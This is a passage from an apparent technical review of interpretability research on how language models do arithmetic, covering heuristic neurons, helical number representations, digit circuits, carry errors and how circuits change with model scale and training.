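The first MLP encodes information about each number separately. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 and 170, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads copy this information to the equals sign, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Six heads were enough for every operation except multiplication, which needed 20.

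The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96. This score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit of any token, scaled so that the full model gets 1 and a model with every part set to its average gets 0. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the isolated circuit gets 96% of problems right.

Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, in the later MLPs to keep faithfulness high. When they plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem, they found that many neurons follow simple rules, which together make up the bag of heuristics. Some fire when a number or the result falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder or matches a pattern of digits, and others fire when the two numbers are equal.

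Two such rules apply to 226 − 68. A neuron in layer 24 fires when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The other rule applies when the first number is even. Rules that depend on only one of the two numbers often supply information to later neurons instead of raising the logits of particular answers.

The table below shows how several rules could single out 158. The first rule is the one from layer 24, and the others are invented examples of the kinds the group found. Each rule adds 1 to the logits of the answers that fit it.

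| Rule | 148 | 151 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result leaves 4 when divided by 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | **4** | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules, though no single rule is enough to identify it. If the neuron for results ending in 8 fires at a tenth of its usual strength, 158 scores 3.1 and 151 still scores 3, so a small error elsewhere could produce the wrong answer.

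Llama's real errors seem to arise in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems Llama got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant rule neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. But together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less. The comparison does not show why a neuron fires too weakly on a particular problem.

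The group could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. This figure depends on a generous method. The researchers devised the rules after looking at the neurons, and counted a match when a neuron's strongest inputs overlapped sufficiently with those the rule predicts. Two ablation experiments provide better evidence:

- They disabled all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other problems. Other rules still supported the right answer, which helps explain why the drop was not larger.
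- They took one problem at a time and disabled neurons from several of the rules that apply to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons from rules that do not apply.

The rules therefore contribute to the answers. But a neuron that fires when a difference is between 150 and 180 must already have combined the two numbers somehow. The bag of heuristics describes when the neurons fire, but doesn't explain how they get the information to do so.

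### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin's group had also tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with the earlier Llama 3 8B, so differences between models cannot explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J because its neurons are easier to analyse, although it got only 80.5% of the sums right, compared with 98% for Llama 3.1 8B.

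They approximate a model's vector for the number a by a weighted combination of

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term places the numbers along a line. Each pair of waves places them around a circle, completing one turn every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and this formula combines one line with four circles.

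Adding on the circles works as it does in Nanda's network, by adding angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle of period 10 but only 3.6° on the circle of period 100, so the shorter periods add precision, as the extra frequencies do in Nanda's network. The method needs no separate carry step because the large circle already includes the carry.

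In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe four steps:

1. The model forms a helix for each number at that number's own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27 use this helix to raise the logit of the answer.

To test the first step, they replaced the vector for one number with the vector for another, using either the actual vector or only its fitted helix. They then measured how much the logit of the newly correct answer rose. For comparison, they also tried the nine directions in which the number vectors vary most, which is as many dimensions as the helix has. They repeated this for five other tasks:

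| Task | Actual vector | Fitted helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix contains most of the information the model needs for addition. Removing it from the number's vector disrupts addition about as much as removing the whole vector. But the helix does worse than the nine main directions on the last three tasks, even the final one, where the model only has to repeat the number a. GPT-J's number vectors evidently contain useful information that the helix leaves out.

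The evidence for the third step is more indirect. At some layers, a helix for a + b captured the last token's contribution to the answer better than the 27 directions of greatest variation. Neurons in layers 14–18 respond mainly to waves in a and b, while those in layers 19–27 respond mainly to waves in a + b. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

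However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. They call it the Clock algorithm, after the algorithm Zhong and colleagues contrasted with the Pizza algorithm, and suggest that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities from Nanda's account. A helix for a + b does not show that the models use the Clock, because a network that finds midpoints can produce the same waves in the sum. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

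### A circuit for each digit

People usually add column by column. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that language models do something similar. They looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity depends on the sum in one column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all require 7 + 1 in the units column, so a neuron that responds similarly to all three may help to produce the last digit.

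Baeumel and colleagues tested these neurons by copying their activity from one sum to another. The model answers 578 for 347 + 231 and 773 for 261 + 512. When the group copied only the activity of the neurons for the units digit from the second sum into the first, the answer became 573, with the last digit from the second sum and the other two from the first.

On addition problems, the intervention changed only the intended digit of the model's answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Some interventions on the units also affected the tens, so the digit circuits are only partly separate. They are also large, with about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer belonging to one of them. Copying a set of neurons that size shows that it contains enough information to change a digit, but most of those neurons may contribute little.

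These experiments used sums without carries. In a further test, the researchers copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231 = 578. If these neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should become 582. The intervention favoured 572 much more strongly than 582, which suggests that the model handles the carry elsewhere.

In *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), another study of Llama, small classifiers could identify carries and sums from the instruction-trained version's internal values by about layer 19, but could reliably identify the individual digits only after about layer 28. These results seem to show the whole answer forming before its separate digits, but that order may be due to how sums were tested. The classifier chose within a narrow range, such as 500–509, where all the numbers have the same first two digits, so it only had to identify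 the last one. Yan also did not intervene in the calculation, so the results do not show when the model uses any of this information.

### A rough estimate and an exact last digit

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a division of labour in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They used a method from *Circuit Tracing* to replace the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. This component consists of features, units that tend to respond to one recognizable property, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how the features affected one another as the model completed 36 + 59.

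Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

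The second path contains a lookup table for adding single digits. There are only 100 ordered pairs of digits, so a model can store them all and use them to find the last digit of sums it has never seen. Memorized facts can therefore be part of a general procedure.

Claude uses the same features in text that contains no explicit sum. When it completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, to get 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 is active here too. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to addition in general, rather than only to recalling the answer to 36 + 59.

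When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. They found no such procedure in their tracing, so a model's explanation of its arithmetic is not reliable evidence of its mechanism. But the tracing is incomplete, because the substitute only approximates the MLPs and the method does not explain why attention heads copy the information they do.

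### Carries on a continuous scale

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carries directly by having Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes one digit at a time, add three ten-digit numbers. Before writing a digit, the model has to estimate how much will carry over from the columns to the right.

Take 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. To choose the first digit, the model needs the carry into the hundreds column. The group defines a "carry potential" that combines the columns to its right:

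14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding this down gives a carry of 1, and 5 + 1 = 6, the correct first digit. This method needs no separate step to work out the carry from the units.

Wen and colleagues found that vectors in the model's last layer are arranged by this continuous value. Vectors with the same column total lie along a path that passes from one digit to the next as the carry potential grows. When the researchers moved a vector along its path, the model's answer changed from one digit to the next. Vectors near the boundary between two digits needed a smaller push than those far from it.

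This arrangement explains where the model makes mistakes. The group assumes that the model's estimate of the carry potential has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the true value is 1.51, the estimate will almost never cross a whole number. At 0.90, it will reach 1 about 2% of the time and produce a false carry. At 0.98, this rises to about 34%. The model's actual errors followed this pattern fairly well and were mostly off by one. The randomness is a simplification, because a model normally does the same internal calculation each time it is given the same problem.

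The column totals are much more reliable than the carries. The researchers corrected the model's output by reading both from its internal values and combining them, which got 86.7% of digits right. Using the true carries instead raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column totals raised it only to 90.5%.

These results suggest that a model that gets a digit wrong may still have a general procedure for carrying that is not precise enough near a boundary. However, the evidence comes mainly from classifiers and the geometry of the last layer, and Wen and colleagues did not identify the circuit that calculates the carry potential.

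### Rival accounts or different levels?

The accounts disagree much less about what a single neuron does. A neuron that fires when a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin's account, part of the units circuit in Baeumel's, and part of the exact path in Claude's. Its input can also come from the circles of a helix.

Suppose the neuron adds up the cosines of the angles between the sum's position and that of 5 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. For a sum ending in 5, all three angles are zero and the total is 3. The next highest total is 0.5, for sums ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If the neuron fires only when the total is above 1, it responds to exactly the sums that end in 5. Similarly, a neuron for results in a certain range can use the line and the circle of period 100.

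Baeumel and colleagues found some direct support for this interpretation. In a small sample of neurons from Llama 3 8B, one neuron in the units circuit responded to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responded to results from 900 to 999. They suggest that heuristics may be parts of digit circuits. If so, the helix would describe how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics would describe how individual neurons respond to them.

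But the accounts still differ on what happens between the input and the answer. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J first builds a representation of the sum, which many later neurons then use. Nikankin and colleagues describe many separate rules that each add a little support for the answer. A model could improve by making the shared representation more precise under the first account, or by adding more rules under the second. Finding a helix for a + b does not show which account is right, because rules that each depend on the sum could jointly produce such a helix. A better test would be to disrupt the helix in GPT-J's middle layers and check whether the later neurons for ranges and for last digits fail together.

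The accounts also differ on how a model determines the tens digit. If Llama 3 8B combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit, as Claude seems to, changing the last digit of 578 to 2 should give 582, which is closer to 578 than 572 is. Baeumel's intervention favoured 572 instead. This suggests that Llama determines the tens digit separately, or that it uses ranges with fixed boundaries, such as 570–579. The result doesn't rule out a rough estimate in Claude, which may add differently.

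Researchers disagree about whether these mechanisms count as algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues say they do not, partly because the mechanism they studied fails on some problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do, even though GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Accuracy alone cannot settle this, since an imprecise algorithm also makes mistakes, but the pattern of errors is more informative. If errors cluster where a carry is nearly ambiguous, as they do in Qwen3-4B, the likely cause is a general procedure with limited precision. If errors depend on which neurons fail to fire, with no such pattern across the numbers, separate rules are the better explanation. Llama 3 8B would be a good model for this comparison because its individual rules are already known in detail.

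## Do larger language models do arithmetic differently from smaller ones?

A network with about 10 million parameters trained only on arithmetic can add more reliably than a language model 800 times its size, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model adds. Small specialized networks also show most clearly how a mechanism changes as accuracy improves, because researchers know exact algorithms for addition and which sums are hardest.

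### Exact addition in small networks

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. Each digit was a separate token, and the network wrote the answer from left to right. To produce a digit, one head reads the two digits in that column, while the other two check the next two columns to the right for a carry. When the researchers disabled the first head, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

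Checking two columns is enough for 45 + 55 but not for 445 + 555, where the carry starts in the units and has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9 before it reaches the thousands. The network failed on such sums. A second network, with a different random seed and optimizer, used essentially the same algorithm and had the same weakness.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tried to remove this weakness. Adding more hard examples sped up training but did not lower the final loss, and giving a one-layer network more heads did not help either. The smallest design that made a large difference had two layers with three heads each. They trained 46 networks in all, and 29 made fewer than 10 errors on a million test problems.

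The accurate networks sort each column into one of three classes: it carries, it doesn't carry, or it carries only if the column to its right does. For 555 + 448, this gives:

| Column | Sum | Carries by itself? | Carries in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | Only if the tens carry | Yes |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | Only if the units carry | Yes |
| Units | 5 + 8 = 13 | Yes | Yes |

The first digit of the answer, 1,003, is therefore 1. If the second number were 443, the units would add up to 8, no column would carry, and the answer would be 998.

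Quirke and colleagues found the steps of this algorithm in all 27 accurate networks that could add. The networks differed in which heads carried out each step and in how many spare parts could do the same job. In one five-digit network, the group identified 48 of the 152 parts as carrying out these steps. When they replaced the outputs of the other parts with averages, the network kept 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 randomly chosen parts instead. Under a harsher ablation, the identified parts preserved 62%. More detailed tests on four networks confirmed that changing a single carry changes exactly the digits that depend on it.

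This looks like an extension of the one-layer network's algorithm. The larger networks still add each column separately and compute which columns carry, but they can pass a carry along any number of columns. Some even compute the one-layer network's simpler carry signal, although the new algorithm makes it redundant.

Learning subtraction extended the mechanism further. The researchers copied an addition network into a larger one and trained it on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one example, 42 of the 48 copied parts still contributed to addition afterwards, and 40 contributed to subtractions with a positive answer, so most of them served both operations. Accuracy was lower when the researchers kept resetting the copied parts to their original weights, so the old circuit had to change to support subtraction.

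Not every small network learns such a clean procedure. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 701,000 parameters to add binary numbers from 0 to 127. After training on three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs, it added the rest correctly. They argue that it converts the digits into magnitudes, calculates with those, and converts the result back into digits, rather than working digit by digit.

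Maltoni and Ferrara's main evidence comes from training the network without any pair in which both numbers were between 32 and 95. Accuracy on these pairs was 93.7%, whereas withholding the same number of pairs with similar strings of digits left it at 100%. A procedure that treats each column separately should not depend on the size of the numbers. But in seven-digit binary, the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those that begin with 01 or 10, so the network was never trained on a pair in which both numbers begin this way. That could also hurt a digit-based method that handles two columns at once. Their second piece of evidence avoids this problem. When they removed information about magnitude from the network's internal values, it could no longer calculate correctly.

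Small size alone therefore doesn't explain why Quirke's networks learned a cleaner algorithm. They also had separate tokens for digits, training data in which 60% of the examples targeted difficult cases, and no other task using their parameters. General language models lack at least the last two advantages.

### General models with 6 to 70 billion parameters

Nikankin and colleagues studied four general models, with Llama 3 8B as the main example. The table gives each model's accuracy on numbers up to 300 and the layer from which a simple classifier could reliably identify the answer.

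| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Answer identifiable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% | Layer 17 of 28 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% | Layer 14 of 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% | Layer 16 of 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% | Layer 39 of 80 |

The division scores of the two weaker models are less impressive than they look, because the answers leave out remainders and half of them are 0.

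The other three models have the same general arrangement as Llama 3 8B, and disabling the relevant rule neurons lowers their accuracy too. The effect is stronger in the Llama models than in the other two. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the 70B model may have a more developed set of rules because of its size and more modern training.

Llama 3 8B has only slightly more parameters than Pythia-6.9B but gets more than three times as many additions right, apparently with the same kind of mechanism. The difference in accuracy must come largely from training or design. A bag of heuristics can therefore be anything from poor to nearly perfect at arithmetic, so finding one in a model is little help in predicting its accuracy.

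Both Llama models get 97% on addition, but the larger one is better at multiplication (99% versus 84%) and worse at division. The ablations show that rule neurons matter in the 70B model, but not whether the gain in multiplication comes from additional rules, more precise ones or something else. They also don't explain why the larger model is worse at division.

The three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices provide even less evidence about size, because they all have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. Their accuracy on two-digit sums does vary, from 77% to 98%. The helix for the sum mattered least in the most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, which might mean that a better model relies more on something else. But Llama's MLPs also have a different design from those of the other two, which could also explain the difference.

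### Three sizes of Llama

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to see whether each model uses the same neurons when a calculation is written in symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much patching them changed the answer, then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three.

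The shared neurons were important at every model size. Ablating the other neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the preference for the right answer, while ablating the shared neurons did far more damage than ablating random ones.

The researchers then labelled the shared neurons using Nikankin's types of rule. The same types appeared in all three models, but in different proportions. Their counts for addition imply the following shares of labels that concern the result, rather than one or both of the numbers being added:

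| Format | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 56% | 76% | 79% |
| Python code | 64% | 84% | 81% |
| Word problem | 44% | 78% | 75% |

The two larger models have proportionally more neurons that respond to the sum itself than the smallest model does, and differ little from each other in this respect. The smallest model may have fewer because it has few layers left in which neurons can respond to a sum it has already worked out. A classifier could not identify its answers more than half the time until layer 14, and did best at layer 15, the last. In the 8B model, the corresponding layers were 19 and 29, which leaves many more layers for such neurons.

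This pattern fits an extended mechanism better than a replaced one. But it is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the 8B model is from the Llama 3 series and the other two are from Llama 3.2, so the models differ in more than parameter count.

Naganna and colleagues also chose each model's neurons using only problems it solved. On multiplication written in symbols, the 1B model solved 21% and the 8B model 75%. If the larger model used a new method for the harder problems and kept the old rules for the easier ones, a list of neurons based on all its correct answers would include neurons from both.

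The 1B model did much better when the same kind of multiplication was written as Python code, solving 73% of the problems. Testing it only with symbols would therefore miss many calculations it can do. A stronger model might likewise become more accurate by using an existing mechanism in more situations, even if the mechanism itself hasn't improved.

To find out why a model fails in one format and succeeds in another, the group copied the activity of the shared neurons from a successful run into a failed one. In the 8B model, this repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that the failures come from the circuit's activity. But the copied activity already contains the answer from the successful run. The repair shows that the model can use these neurons to produce an answer in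 either format, but not where the failed calculation went wrong, which could be in earlier layers that the formats do not share.

### One model over most of its training

A single model at different stages of training avoids the problem of comparing different designs. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the end of its training at step 143,000. They asked three questions:

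- When do the final rules appear? The share of the final rule neurons that already followed the same rule rose gradually, starting from the earliest version they examined.
- Did earlier versions rely on other rules? Neurons that kept their rule to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution at each checkpoint. The rest came from neurons that later lost their role.
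- Did another mechanism do the work at first? Disabling 25 relevant rule neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, while disabling random important neurons did much less damage.

The researchers conclude that the bag of heuristics developed steadily and did not replace another mechanism. In this report's terms, the algorithm was conserved and extended, although some of the neurons changed. That change may be smaller than it seems, because a slight shift in a neuron could move it across the threshold the researchers used to decide whether it follows a rule.

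However, step 23,000 was the first checkpoint at which Pythia did arithmetic reasonably well. If Pythia relied on stored sums at first, it could have replaced them before the study began. Similarly, a study of Nanda's network that began only after the network could add new pairs of numbers would have found the rotation circuit but missed most of the memorizing phase.

Pythia also got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right at the end of training, so its training history doesn't show how a model gets from there to Llama's 97%. The ablations tested the neurons that produce the answer, not the earlier steps that supply them with information, so those steps could have changed unnoticed while the later neurons continued to follow the same rules.

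### Different heads for numbers of different lengths

A single model may also use different circuits for different versions of the same task. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), Sun, Sun and Shepard tested how Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, adds numbers of one to eight digits. They treated each of the 64 combinations of lengths, such as a three-digit number plus a six-digit one, as a separate task.

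For each task, they used activation patching to map which attention heads matter for the answer. The maps fell roughly into three groups:

- When both numbers had the same length, the most important heads were mostly in the later layers.
- When one number had a single digit, there were two concentrations, one in the early layers and one in the later ones.
- For all other combinations, the important heads were spread throughout the model.

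Accuracy showed a similar split. It fell as the numbers grew longer, but more slowly when one of them had a single digit. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, although the order doesn't affect the sum.

Sun and colleagues describe the differences between the maps as changes of algorithm, but the maps cannot establish this because they show which heads matter, not what those heads do. Longer numbers take up more tokens, so a model may need a different head to fetch the matching digit from farther away, even if it then adds the digits in the same way. Quirke's networks, for example, used different heads for the same steps.

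The maps also leave out the MLPs, on the assumption that these mainly store and retrieve facts. But in the four models Nikankin's group studied, the MLPs produce the answers. Sun and colleagues accept that the algorithms themselves still have to be reverse engineered.

Their results still matter for comparing models of different sizes. If a small model can add only short numbers while a larger one can also add long ones, testing each on the longest sums it can handle would confuse the effect of model size with the effect of number length. The comparison needs to use problems that both models can solve, but a finding about short sums may not apply to long ones, even within a single model.

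### Errors on long sums

Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the internals of the largest models, but they can study the models' mistakes. For *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google gave several commercial and open models 100 random addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. On long numbers, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which usually computed the sum with a short program.

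Most of the wrong answers were one of two kinds of mistake. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 412,305 + 236,172 is 648,477, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 4,359,222. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum.

The other kind is a close carry error, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 245 + 314 = 559, the units add up to 9, and an unnecessary carry gives 569.

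| Model | Share of errors of these two kinds (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while misalignment was more common in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how accurate the best current systems are.

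Some of the errors depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and puts any left over in a shorter token at the end. The model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token. When GPT-4o and Claude misaligned numbers, they most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to have a token for each digit, usually shifted it by one. Models with similar mechanisms can therefore make different mistakes because their tokenizers differ.

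For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose a simple model in which each one goes wrong independently with probability p. If a sum has n close carries and no other source of error, then

probability of a correct answer = (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If a model gets each one wrong 2% of the time, it has a 74% chance of getting all 15 right. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, that chance rises to 93%. A large gain in accuracy could therefore come from performing the same procedure slightly more precisely.

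To test the formula, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose p to match the overall error rate. They then compared where the first error occurred with where the formula predicted it. The match was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several language models made fewer mistakes than predicted on the last close carry.

These errors resemble those of Qwen3-4B, which Wen and colleagues explain by an imprecise estimate of the carry. The resemblance doesn't show that the larger models use the same mechanism, though any explanation of their arithmetic must account for the errors. Separate rules that each fail occasionally could produce similar errors, and so could a column-by-column procedure with an unreliable carry step. Some of the models can also write intermediate reasoning before they answer, in which case the mistake may not have occurred within a single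 forward pass.

### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size on how a general model does arithmetic. A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the same text with the same tokenizer, using several random seeds for each size. Researchers would also save versions from before the models could do arithmetic, so that they could see an early change of mechanism.

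Researchers would need a task on which accuracy still rises with model size. Multiplication or long addition would be more useful than adding numbers up to 300, which Llama 3 8B and 70B already do equally well. The researchers should then separate the problems that every model solves from those that only the larger ones solve. Studying only the first set could show that models of different sizes use the same mechanism on easy problems, but not what makes the larger models better.

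The decisive test would be to disable the parts of a large model that have no counterpart in a small one. If the large model then still solved easier problems with the small model's rules, but failed on harder ones in the same way the small model does, it would not have replaced those rules. Disabling the rules instead would help show whether the added parts build on them or only outweigh them.

Quirke's networks come closest to this design, because researchers could compare one-layer and two-layer networks on the same task and identify the step responsible for the difference. Doing the same with general models would take far more compute, since each model size would need several full training runs.

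## Do the circuits for other language tasks survive scale and further training?

The Pythia models come close to the experiment that is missing for arithmetic. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained them on the same text at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published versions saved throughout training. They are poor at sums, but most of them can finish certain simple sentences correctly. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four such tasks over 300 billion tokens of training:

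- Indirect object: after "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to", the model should prefer Ann to Tom.
- Pronoun: after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", it should prefer "he" to "she".
- Later year: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should prefer two digits above 32.
- Agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the group searched at many points in training for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, because patching every connection in turn would have taken too long.

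### Three steps to the right name

The group examined the algorithm itself only for the indirect-object task, which researchers understand best. It has three steps:

1. At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads and induction heads (which recur in models of many sizes) detect that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads, named after the subject of the sentence, send a signal to the last position to ignore Tom.
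3. Name-mover heads at the last position look for a name to copy. The signal steers them away from Tom, so they attend to Ann and raise the logit for that name. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

To check whether a model still works this way, Tigges and colleagues calculated a share for each step:

share = effect of the heads of the expected kind / effect of all the heads that feed that step

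The effect is how much the model's preference for the right name changes when the researchers disable those heads. If the expected heads account for 3.5 units of change and all the heads for 5, the share is 70%.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed level once the circuit had formed, at above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. The rest of the effect came from heads that fit no known role. These heads could have been part of a second mechanism, but it did not gradually replace the known one.

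Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost this ability just as a head in the last layer gained it. The model's performance stayed the same because other heads took over. A researcher who disabled only the early name mover late in training might find little effect and wrongly conclude that the model had abandoned the algorithm.

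Circuits also tended to be bigger in bigger models. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of parts in its circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for indirect objects and for agreement, and 0.9 for later years, though each figure comes from only a handful of models. Tigges and colleagues think the additional heads share the old roles instead of taking on new ones, which would mean that the mechanism is conserved but spread over more parts.

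### Tasks that scale hardly improves

The group chose these tasks because small models can learn them. By the end of training, all the models except the smallest performed about equally well on each task. Larger models did not consistently learn faster. Those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the indirect-object task more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

These results are good evidence that a mechanism which already works can survive a large increase in model size and much further training. They are more limited evidence about capability, because the model with 2.8 billion parameters is hardly better at these tasks than the one with 160 million, so there is little improvement for a change of mechanism to explain. Performance on the indirect-object task does rise between 70 and 160 million parameters, but the 70-million-parameter model never learns the task, so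 it has no circuit to compare. The comparisons over time also begin only after the circuit has formed, when performance is already nearly flat.

Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms, would show different trends.

### The same circuit in a larger GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. They found that all the kinds of attention heads in the smaller model's circuit were active in the larger model too.

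One kind of head, the negative mover head, behaved differently in the two models. Negative mover heads lower the logit of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, including the right one, which perhaps keeps the model from being overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, one such head attends only to the second mention of the repeated name, so it lowers the logit of the wrong answer. This head contributed more than any other to the model's preference for the right name.

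This looks like an extension, with the larger model using an old part more precisely. But the difference between the two GPT-2 models may not be due to size. The copy-suppression heads in Pythia also help by making the wrong name less likely, even in the 160-million-parameter model, which is about the size of GPT-2 small.

Merullo and colleagues also found a way for an old circuit to support a new ability. They asked GPT-2 medium for the colour of one of three objects, such as a pencil on a table with a necklace and a lighter. The model always gave one of the three colours, but it gave the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads most important for this task, 25 were also in its indirect-object circuit. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in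 the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The model therefore already had most of what the task requires. Training might produce similar gains by making an existing circuit work on more inputs, though the experiment shows only that such a gain is possible.

### Syllogisms that the smallest models cannot do

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) found a larger effect of model size. The models it tested read "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and should prefer C to B. GPT-2 medium's average accuracy on three versions of this task was more than five times that of GPT-2 small.

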